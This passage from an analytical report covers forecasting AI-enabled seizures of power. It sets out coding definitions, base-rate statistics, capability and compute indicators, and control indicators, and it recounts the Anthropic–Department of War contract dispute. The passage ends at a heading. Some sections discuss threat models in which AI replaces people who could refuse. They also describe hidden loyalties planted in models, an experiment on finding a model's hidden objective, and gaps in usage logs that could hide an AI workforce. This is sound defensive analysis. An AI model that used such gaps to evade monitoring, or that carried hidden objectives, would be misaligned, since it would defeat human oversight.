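80,000 Hours uses a different standard, under which a small number of people must make all the important decisions about the future, so seizing control of one government wouldn't be enough. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, uses looser wording in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, where a small group gains "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". A coder could easily accept a case under one wording and reject it under the other.

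Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of influence over its long-term future and of any realistic way to regain it. They note that handing decisions to AI does not by itself prove such a loss. But someone coding cases for a dataset could not confirm that a loss was permanent while there was still time to act.

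| Definition | What must have happened | Would two coders agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Stead and Hobbs | AI lets a small group disempower a majority, with no way to contest or reverse it | Unlikely, except in extreme cases |
| 80,000 Hours | A few people make all the important decisions about the future | Unlikely, because they would need to know who really decides |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Humanity permanently loses its influence and any way to regain it | No, because nobody can observe permanence |
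| Forethought | A small group uses AI to seize power over a state | Probably for a sudden coup, less so for a gradual one |
| Powell and Thyne | State insiders illegally and overtly try to unseat the chief executive | Usually, but the rule omits self-coups and most seizures by companies |

The verdicts in the last column are judgements, since nobody has tested these definitions on real cases of AI-driven power concentration. Fictional cases give some idea of how hard it could be to date a seizure of power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, which any coder could date. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, a council of officials and AI executives gains influence from 2029 onwards. By 2035 the executives could take over the council but don't need to, because their AI systems already steer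 its decisions. One coder might date the seizure to 2032, another to 2035, and a third might record no seizure.

Real self-coups have the same problem. Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of a healthy democracy that became authoritarian step by step, and he finds it hard to say when the coup happened.

The simple percentage of agreement would be a poor test of a definition, because coders agree easily about uneventful years. Suppose two coders each find 10 events in 1,000 country-years, but only five are the same. They agree on 99% of country-years and on only a third of the 15 events that either of them found. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

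κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement, so κ is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

A more workable target event has two parts:

- In one country, a person or group removes the chief executive, or disables the legislature, the highest court or a national election, in a way that was unlawful under the rules in force a year earlier.
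- Nobody has reversed this a year later.

The first part covers company leaders and sitting presidents as well as soldiers. It uses the previous year's rules so that a leader can't make a seizure count as lawful by changing the rules just beforehand. The second part replaces "can no longer check or reverse" with something a coder can observe. A year is as arbitrary a cutoff as Powell and Thyne's seven days. Coders could record attempts provisionally until the year has passed.

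It is best to list seizures of power and separately code AI's role in each as absent, helpful, or a replacement for people whose cooperation the plotters would otherwise have needed. Only seizures in the last category count as the forecasting target. Coders would probably still disagree about which category a seizure belongs in, because that depends on what would have happened without AI, but they could at least agree on the list of seizures.

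This definition misses a slow and lawful concentration of power. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue but a handful of people make the political decisions that matter. The list would contain no date for such a change, so forecasters would have to track the balance of power directly.

### What no past cases can show

The absence of any recorded case is much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose someone has watched two countries, such as the United States and China, for ten years and seen no event. If the annual risk in each country is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of 20 quiet country-years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

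*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

At the usual standard of evidence, 20 quiet country-years can't rule out an annual risk of almost 14%, which is several times the worldwide rate of coup attempts since 1950.

| Country-years with no event | 95% upper bound on annual risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When there are many country-years, dividing three by their number gives almost the same answer. With only two countries to watch, it would take about 150 years to bring the bound down to 1%.

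The upper bound is not an estimate of the risk. Twenty quiet country-years would happen about 67% of the time if the annual risk were 2%, and about 98% of the time if it were 0.1%. A quiet record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk, even though the higher risk is 20 times as large.

A forecaster's conclusion would depend mostly on her starting point. If she starts with an estimate of 0.5% and gives it the weight of one event in 200 country-years, then 20 more country-years without an event lower it to one in 220, or 0.45%. If she starts at 5% and gives that the weight of one event in 20 country-years, the same 20 country-years without an event lower it to one in 40, or 2.5%.

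Even 20 country-years probably overstates the amount of relevant evidence. Years in which AI was too weak to help anyone seize power provide no evidence about the risk once it is strong enough. The two countries are also not independent observations if similar AI systems reach both at about the same time. If capabilities keep improving, a decade without incident is weak evidence about the next decade.

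### Which coup predictors carry over

Forecasters have no past events to learn from, so they have to choose predictors by reasoning about the mechanism. The table lists the main predictors of coups and instability, with what each would correspond to if plotters needed AI more than people. The last column is a judgement about the theory, and no one has estimated these effects.

| Coup predictor | AI counterpart | Likely change in its value |
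|---|---|---|
| Recent coup | A leader's earlier success in escaping a court, legislature or company board | Much weaker |
| Government crisis | An emergency that speeds up AI deployment, or a clash between a government and a developer | Keeps its force |
| State repression | AI surveillance and selective enforcement of the law | Keeps its force or grows |
| Discrimination against a minority | AI systems that target particular groups | Uncertain |
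| Purges | Replacement of officials, soldiers or a developer's staff with obedient AI | Grows |
| Slow economic growth | Job losses from automation | Growth itself may mislead |
| Insecure property rights | Government seizure or forced merger of AI developers | Uncertain |
| Factional or partly democratic regime | The same condition | Keeps some force, but full democracy protects less |
| Low income, high infant mortality | None | Mostly lost |
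| War in neighbouring states | Military rivalry with another AI power | Changes from local to global |
| Large or politically influential army | The automated share of the armed forces, and who commands it | Headcount loses its meaning |
| Army split into rival forces | Several independent suppliers of military AI | Uncertain |
| Plotters' rank | Plotters' level of access to the best AI | Access may matter more than rank |

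Coup history loses the most predictive value, because past coups show that plotters can trust one another, which matters less when they need few recruits. It also can't warn of a first case. But a leader who has already ignored a court or sidelined a board has shown both the intention and the ability to get around a check on their power, so smaller episodes like these may still be informative.

Poverty would be a misleading indicator, because the countries with the most advanced AI have low infant mortality. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, and Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. That protection would weaken as machines replaced soldiers, unless the machines were at least as hard to turn against those institutions.

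The relationship between economic growth and coup risk could even reverse. Today, coups are more common when growth is slow, perhaps because slow growth makes people discontented. But AI could cause rapid growth and widespread job losses at the same time, so a forecaster who looked only at growth might conclude that risk was falling while discontent was rising.

Of the indicators used to forecast coups, crises probably carry over best to AI-driven seizures of power, because they give leaders a reason to act quickly and with less scrutiny. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for conflicts over who controls AI. It is too early to know whether such disputes predict anything. They might be a healthy sign, since a developer that argues with a government can still refuse it.

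Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, which is similar to splitting an army into rival forces. The evidence from coups is discouraging, because Gassebner and colleagues did not find that divided forces predict coups. Using several suppliers would also offer little protection if they all built their products with the same underlying model.

The mechanism suggests some predictors that coup models have never needed:

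- **Replaceability:** how many of the jobs needed to seize and run a state AI can do without a person who could refuse.
- **Exclusive access:** how far the best AI available to a small group exceeds what its rivals and overseers can use.
- **Unchecked control:** how few people can change what powerful AI systems obey, or use them without anyone reviewing the records.
- **Dependence on one supplier:** how much of the government and army relies on AI from a single developer.
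- **Independence from taxpayers:** how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies.

Research on oil states suggests that governments that live off natural resources tend to become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. Forethought expects large revenues from AI to have a similar effect.

The theory implies that these conditions multiply one another's effects, so a model that only adds them up would probably be wrong. Exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist may achieve little if thousands of officials can still refuse to carry out the plan. A fully automated army is much less dangerous if no small group can change its orders. To capture this, a logistic model would need a term such as *b*₃*x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ is replaceability and *x*₂ is unchecked control. Nobody can estimate *b*₃ without any events to fit it to, but a forecaster can still treat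 high values of both as more alarming than a very high value of one.

Some of the new predictors would also give much more warning than others. Replacing an army's soldiers would take years and leave a record in budgets and contracts, while a chief executive could gain unrestricted access to a new model in an afternoon.

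## Indicators of who has the most capable AI

A chief executive can gain exclusive access to a powerful model only if the model exists and nobody else has one as capable. Capability indicators measure how unequally AI capability, or the means to build it, is distributed. Rough measurements already exist for five of these indicators.

| Indicator | Data | How often | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
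| Shares of AI computing power | Outside estimates | Irregularly | Three developers used 20–30% of the world total in 2025 |
| Leading developer's lead over a rival | Scores on shared tests | At major releases | About two months, November 2026 |
| Lag of downloadable models | Scores on shared tests | Several times a year | Three to seven months, late 2026 |
| Gap between internal and released models | Developers' disclosures, leaks | No schedule | At least two months at Anthropic, December 2026 |
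| Automation of AI research | Company records, staff surveys | No schedule | AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's new code, May 2026 |

### Shares of computing power

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, so one sign of concentration is how few organisations hold the world's computing power, or compute. A simple count of holders would treat a giant and a start-up alike. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, adds up the squares of the shares instead:

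*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

If one owner has everything, *H* is 1. The inverse, 1/*H*, is the effective number of holders, meaning the number of equal holders that would give the same index. Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of all compute. Then

*H* = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30,

and the effective number of holders is 3.3. If the two largest merge, the shares become 70, 20 and 10%, *H* rises to 0.54 and the effective number falls to 1.9. Small holders hardly matter. If the company with 10% split into ten equal parts instead, the effective number would rise only from 3.3 to 3.4.

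Real shares are much harder to get. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI trends. That combined figure isn't enough to calculate an effective number of holders. If the three companies split 25% evenly and thousands of small users shared the rest, the effective number would be about 48. If one of the three used nearly all of the 25% and a single other company used the remaining 75%, it would be 1.6.

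The estimate also measures who uses compute rather than who owns it, and developers rent much of theirs. If four developers each used a quarter of the supply, but two of them rented from the same cloud company, there would be four effective users and 2.7 effective owners. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year.

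### Why compute is an incomplete proxy

Equal compute doesn't produce equally capable AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, illustrates this with figures on the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese report on his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

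Outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute developers use to train their models. Developers keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) explains, so outsiders have to infer it. Estimates based on a model's capability will be too high if the developer has found a more efficient way to train it.

A warning system that tracked only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would miss some frontier models, although a commenter in the discussion backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform* noted that Anthropic's strongest models may well have exceeded that size. California's and New York's AI safety laws use the same threshold, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵.

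Differences in efficiency can also hide concentration. Suppose two developers have equal compute, but one gets three times as much capability out of each operation. Their shares of useful compute are 75% and 25%, so the effective number of holders is 1.6 instead of 2.

Compute is still worth tracking. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it to run experiments and generate training data. Compute limits how many copies of a model a group can run at once, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to replace thousands of officials.

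### The leader's lead over its rivals

Test scores measure capability more directly. On 23 October 2026, four developers were within five points of one another on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

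A five-point gap means little to someone who doesn't know the scale, so analysts often convert it into a lag, the time between the leader first reaching a score and a rival matching it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had scored 177.4 in September, so OpenAI was roughly two months behind. This may overstate OpenAI's lag, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

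Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A token is a word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N) / *N*.

Lower loss is better, and so is lower perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed perplexity as a standard measure for comparing developers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures, but the two companies measured loss on different text, so we can't tell from their figures which is ahead.

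Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn by trial and error. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a forecaster who ranked the three models by loss would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 first.

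A developer that wanted to hide its lead could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't choose a model by its loss. Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to lower. The developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie.

### Downloadable models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can't revoke access to those copies, so the lag between the best closed model and the best open one roughly limits how long a developer can keep a capability to itself. The limit is only rough because large models need more compute than most people have.

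In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, future measurements of the lag would depend on American developers' models, which are currently about three months further behind.

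The measured lag of open models depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, and then drops. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 days had passed. Two analysts using the same data could disagree by months if one measured lags at release and the other just before the next release.

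The measured gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures hacking skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers several other abilities.

| Published | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
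| July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General | About 3 months | Raschka |

Open models are further behind on some abilities than on others, which is why the lag in the table appears to more than double in a year and then halve in two months. AISI found that the lag on hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. For anyone worried about a seizure of power, this lag matters more than the general average, because a small group might use hacking against a government.

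Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which also end up in training data.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of the advantage when the pace of progress changes. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or eight points on its capability index, which is two points a month. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November on the company's version of that index, or 3.5 points a month. At that pace, a four-month lag would equal 14 points.

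An open model that is months behind the leading models can still do serious damage. Epoch AI found that one such model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A shorter lag between open and leading models limits one group's exclusive advantage but also puts such tools in more hands.

### Internal and released models

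All the lags above compare models that the public can use. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The gap in time is harder to measure, because nobody knows when the public will get a model as good as the internal one, but we can estimate a minimum. Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 in September and still hadn't released anything that good in early December, so its internal lead was at least two months. If the best open model is about three months behind the best released one, it is at least five months behind the best AI in existence. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from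 different tests.

OpenAI's internal lead looks similar when measured by loss. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the difference of 0.029 equals about two months of progress. The calculation leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning.

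Employees describe the gap in stronger terms. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of the size of a gap, but the models' results support them. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

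The gap shrinks suddenly at each release, which makes its trend hard to read. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.1 to August, which would make Anthropic's gap that month only 1.2 points. Raschka's count of days implies a release on 1 September, in which case the best public model in August was still Fable 5 and the gap was 5.9 points. Depending on a difference of a few days in the release date, the gap either grew nearly sixfold by November or hardly changed.

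Mills also reports a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If developers did that, open models would catch up with the last public release within a few months, and the measured open-weight lag would fall to zero while the internal models continued to improve. A forecaster relying on the lag would think capability was spreading when it was becoming more exclusive. To avoid this error, she would need regular scores for the internal models, perhaps from the independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit. She would also need to know who may use those models, which is a question about control.

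### How much AI research AI does

A lead could grow by itself if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. Suppose a developer is two months ahead and progresses *k* times as fast as a rival whose pace stays the same. After *t* months, its lead in months of the rival's progress is

2 + (*k* − 1)*t*.

After a year, the lead is 4.4 months if *k* is 1.2 and 14 months if *k* is 2. An early-warning system therefore needs a good estimate of *k*, which the available measurements are far from providing.

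The most detailed published figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity, and it expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

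None of these figures is *k*. Much of a developer's progress depends on things that faster coding doesn't help with, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If AI multiplies the speed of a share *w* of the work by *m*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

*k* = 1 / (1 − *w* + *w*/*m*).

*My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. In the formula, this corresponds to a *w* of about 35 to 45%, so even infinitely fast engineering would raise *k*, the overall speedup, to no more than 1.8.

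Small differences in *w* greatly change the productivity gain needed to double overall progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling would require making staff about 40 times as fast, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about five times as fast would be enough. Under the formula, Anthropic's estimate implies a *w* of about 51%, and Redwood's implies about 63%. The formula is a simplification, since a developer can reorganize its work around the tasks that have become faster, but it shows why two informed groups can look at the same productivity figures and reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

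The data could also be much better. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

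Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate their compute. Anthropic published its own readings with the proposal, but readings from one developer can't show whether it is pulling ahead, because *k* compares a developer with its rivals. If every leading developer automated its research equally fast, they could all speed up while the gaps in months between them stayed the same.

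### Combining the indicators

Researchers have proposed an AI Power Disparity Index that would combine many measurements into a single figure, much as the Human Development Index combines income, health and education. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The index would cover four aspects of this power: A's resources, how A uses them, which of B's actions A can affect, and how likely B is to comply.

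So far this is a design with some example indicators and no measurements. Its designers recommend choosing the final components with the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of anonymous surveys and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

Expert agreement doesn't settle how to add up unlike things. Suppose an index has two components, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
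|---|---|---|
| Concentration of compute | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gap between internal and released models | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Index with 70% of the weight on compute | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the same measurements, power disparity rises under equal weights and falls under the others. The choice of scale also affects the result. If a score of 1 means a 24-month gap instead of a 12-month gap, every reading of that component halves, and so does its influence. An economist can add apples to cars using their prices, and a coup forecaster can fit weights to past coups. The designers of this index have neither prices nor past events to use, so even carefully collected weights would be opinions.

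Averaging also lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, which suits conditions that matter mainly in combination poorly, and exclusive access and replaceability seem to be such conditions. If one scores 1 and the other 0, their ordinary average is 0.5, while their geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0. A forecaster would do better to follow each component separately. If officials insist on one number, she could report its range under all plausible weights, which in the example would show that it is unclear whether disparity rose.

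### Does capability come before political power?

These indicators are useful as warnings only if concentrated capability comes before a seizure of power. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) treat capability as a measure of national power. They propose tracking a country's total compute and its number of frontier models, both in the latest generation and in earlier ones. They compare this to air forces, in which a few modern jets can beat a larger fleet of old ones. But they assume that compute determines national power, and accept that people can reasonably dispute their main assumptions. They also treat each country as a single owner, so their measures would miss a shift of power from a parliament to a president or a company.

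A government that already controls the police and the courts could acquire advanced AI by taking over a developer by decree. No capability indicator would change at first, because the models, the compute and the lags would stay the same. In China, where the ruling party already has great power over companies, this route may be more likely than one in which AI capability comes before political power.

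A capability gap is also not enough by itself to cause a seizure of power. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models much stronger than anything the public can use, and neither has seized power. Perhaps the models aren't good enough yet, too many people inside the companies would object, or nobody there wants to. Capability indicators don't show which of these explanations is right.

AI capability seems similar to the slow-changing conditions in coup forecasting, which help show where a seizure of power is possible but not when one will happen. Suppose a large capability gap preceded every AI-driven seizure (a 100% hit rate) but was also present in half of all country-years without one (a 50% false alarm rate). Observing a gap would then only double the odds of a seizure, from 1:999 to about 1:500. The absence of a gap would be much more informative, because it would rule out a seizure.

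Those rates are invented, but they suggest that capability indicators are more useful for reassurance than for warning, and that the reassurance may not last. If the leading developers always keep their best models to themselves, the countries that matter most will have a large gap every year. A large gap would then no longer help forecasters tell dangerous years from safe ones, and they would have to rely on changes in its size.

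## Indicators of who controls powerful AI

Control indicators measure how few people can direct powerful AI and how weakly others check them. Two developers with equally strong unreleased models can differ greatly in how easily one person could misuse them. At one company, changing a model's instructions might require several teams to agree and leave a record that outsiders can read, while at another the chief executive might be able to do it alone.

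Nobody collects these measurements regularly yet. In the tables below, "proposed" means a published work recommends the safeguard or disclosure that the indicator would measure. "Inferred" means the indicator follows only from the theory of how AI could replace people who might refuse to cooperate. Most of the proposals come from Forethought, which wrote them as rules for developers and governments, so nobody has tested even the proposed indicators as measurements.

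### Inside the developers

| Indicator | Source of data | Change if control is concentrating | How it could mislead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who must approve a change to a top model's instructions or access rules | Permission settings, change records | Falls | Approvers all answer to one boss | Proposed |
| Share of executives' AI use that someone independent logs and reviews | Usage logs, auditors | Falls | Unlogged copies, aides' accounts | Proposed |
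| Depth of outsiders' access | Evaluators' contracts and reports | Falls | Narrow scope, redactions | Proposed |
| Staff who can use the best internal model | Access lists | Falls | Most staff get a weaker version | Proposed |
| Computing power that the usage logs don't account for | Data-centre records | Rises | Small uses are too small to notice | Inferred |

Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission before anyone uses a model without guardrails, meaning one that would not refuse harmful requests. It also recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development, so that no one person could plant a hidden loyalty in a model.

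Counting approvers is easy, but the count is only useful if they are independent. If each of *k* approvers would block an improper change with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

If each approver has a 30% chance of refusing (*r* = 30%), five who decide independently would stop the change 83% of the time. If all five always make the same decision, they would stop it 30% of the time. A developer could truthfully report five approvers in both cases, so a forecaster would also want to know who can dismiss them and how often they have refused.

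Executives are the hardest people to monitor, because they may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. One way to check the logs is to compare them with the computing power the data centre actually used. If the logs account for only 94% of it, the missing 6% could run a large hidden AI workforce. But this check would miss a chief executive who asked an unrestricted model for political advice, because that would use far too little computing power to be noticed.

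Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and storing copies of the fingerprint in several places. Recomputing it later would show whether the model had been altered since, but would not reveal a loyalty planted during training.

Outsiders need deep access to a model to find a hidden objective. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. The number of outside evaluators is therefore a poor indicator by itself. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named five outside organisations it had worked with on testing. A forecaster can't tell from that answer who inside OpenAI could change a model's instructions.

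### Inside the state

| Indicator | Source of data | Change if control is concentrating | How it could mislead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of military, police and administrative work done without people who could refuse | Staffing tables, budgets, procurement records | Rises | Secret programmes, officials who approve everything | Inferred |
| Independent developers behind the state's critical AI | Contracts | Falls | Several resellers of one model | Proposed |
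| Largest share of military AI that one person can command | Command rules | Rises | Emergency powers, compliant co-signers | Proposed |
| Time needed to replace the main supplier | Transition plans, actual switches | Rises | Deadlines that nobody meets | Inferred |

Some of this information is already public. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect a loss of human control over AI systems. They rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value for detection. They were worried about AI rather than the people directing it, but the same documents could show a police force buying software in place of analysts.

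User numbers are easier to find but less useful. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026). A soldier who writes reports with a chatbot can still refuse an order, so this figure doesn't measure how many people AI has replaced.

A better measure is how many people a particular task requires. Suppose a tax authority once needed 200 investigators to audit the government's 1,000 loudest critics and now needs four. The number of people who could object has fallen by 98%, even if the authority's total staff is unchanged. Nextgov reported in 2025 that the Trump administration hoped AI could make up for staffing losses. If agencies keep doing the same work with far fewer people, the number of people each task requires will fall, even if the government only wants to save money.

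Governments can also keep officials in the approval process without giving them a real chance to refuse. An official who has to approve 600 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Bollinger and colleagues found that people review an AI agent's work less critically once it has proved useful. If officials almost never reject a recommendation, the AI may be very accurate, or the officials may have stopped reading. An inspector could find out which by adding some clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the officials approve.

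### Between developers and governments

| Indicator | Source of data | Change if control is concentrating | How it could mislead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of government AI contracts that let the supplier rule out some lawful uses | Contracts, official memoranda, court records | Falls | Secret annexes, limits that nobody can enforce | Proposed |
| Advanced models that the executive can use but legislators, courts and auditors can't | Announcements, access lists | Rises | Others get an older version or little computing power | Proposed |
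| Threats or penalties against suppliers that keep limits | Official statements, lawsuits, leaks | Rises | Private threats, suppliers that give in quietly | Inferred |

Forethought considers contracts an especially promising safeguard, because they are fairly easy to set up and can give each side a veto over dangerous uses. As it points out, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, but it has other ways to get the terms it wants. Stead and Hobbs list policy, force and coercion among the ways somebody could gain control of AI systems almost instantly.

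### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, tried to make Anthropic give up its remaining limits on military use of its Claude models. The most detailed account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see what the Department did with the model. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. An indicator based only on whether a log existed would have been reassuring even though Anthropic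 could not read the log.

| Date | What happened | Who could see it | What an indicator would have registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Department told Anthropic to drop all its limits | The two sides | Pressure on a supplier |
| 9 January 2026 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract | The public | Suppliers' vetoes at risk across the Department |
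| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening to exclude it or compel it to supply Claude without limits | People at a private meeting | A sharp rise in pressure |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused | The public | A supplier still able to say no |
| 27 February | President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with it | The public | A penalty for refusing, and one supplier fewer |
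| 5 March | The Department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | Officials | About six months needed to replace a supplier |
| April | Some agencies reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model | Readers of press reports | Early access for the executive |
| 27 August | The district court ruled against the government | The public | A court acting as a check |
| 25 September | An appeals court upheld an exclusion under a different law | The public | A weaker check |

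A forecaster who relied on public documents would have had 49 days' warning, from Hegseth's January memorandum to the ban. Someone with access to the negotiations would have had at least 85, because the two sides were already discussing the limits by email on 4 December. News reports in January and February, based on unnamed sources, described both sides' positions and so narrowed the gap between what outsiders and insiders knew. These are lead times for a government penalising a supplier. Nobody seized power, so the case can't show whether such a penalty is an early sign of a seizure.

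Official statements were a poor guide to the private negotiations. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" on a contract. An indicator based on public statements would have recorded a complete break while they were still exchanging drafts.

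In the April entry, two of the government-developer indicators moved in different directions at once. Parts of the executive were gaining early access to a powerful Anthropic model, while another part had banned the company. A forecaster who recorded only the ban would have concluded that the government was losing access to Anthropic's best AI.

### What the courts disagreed about

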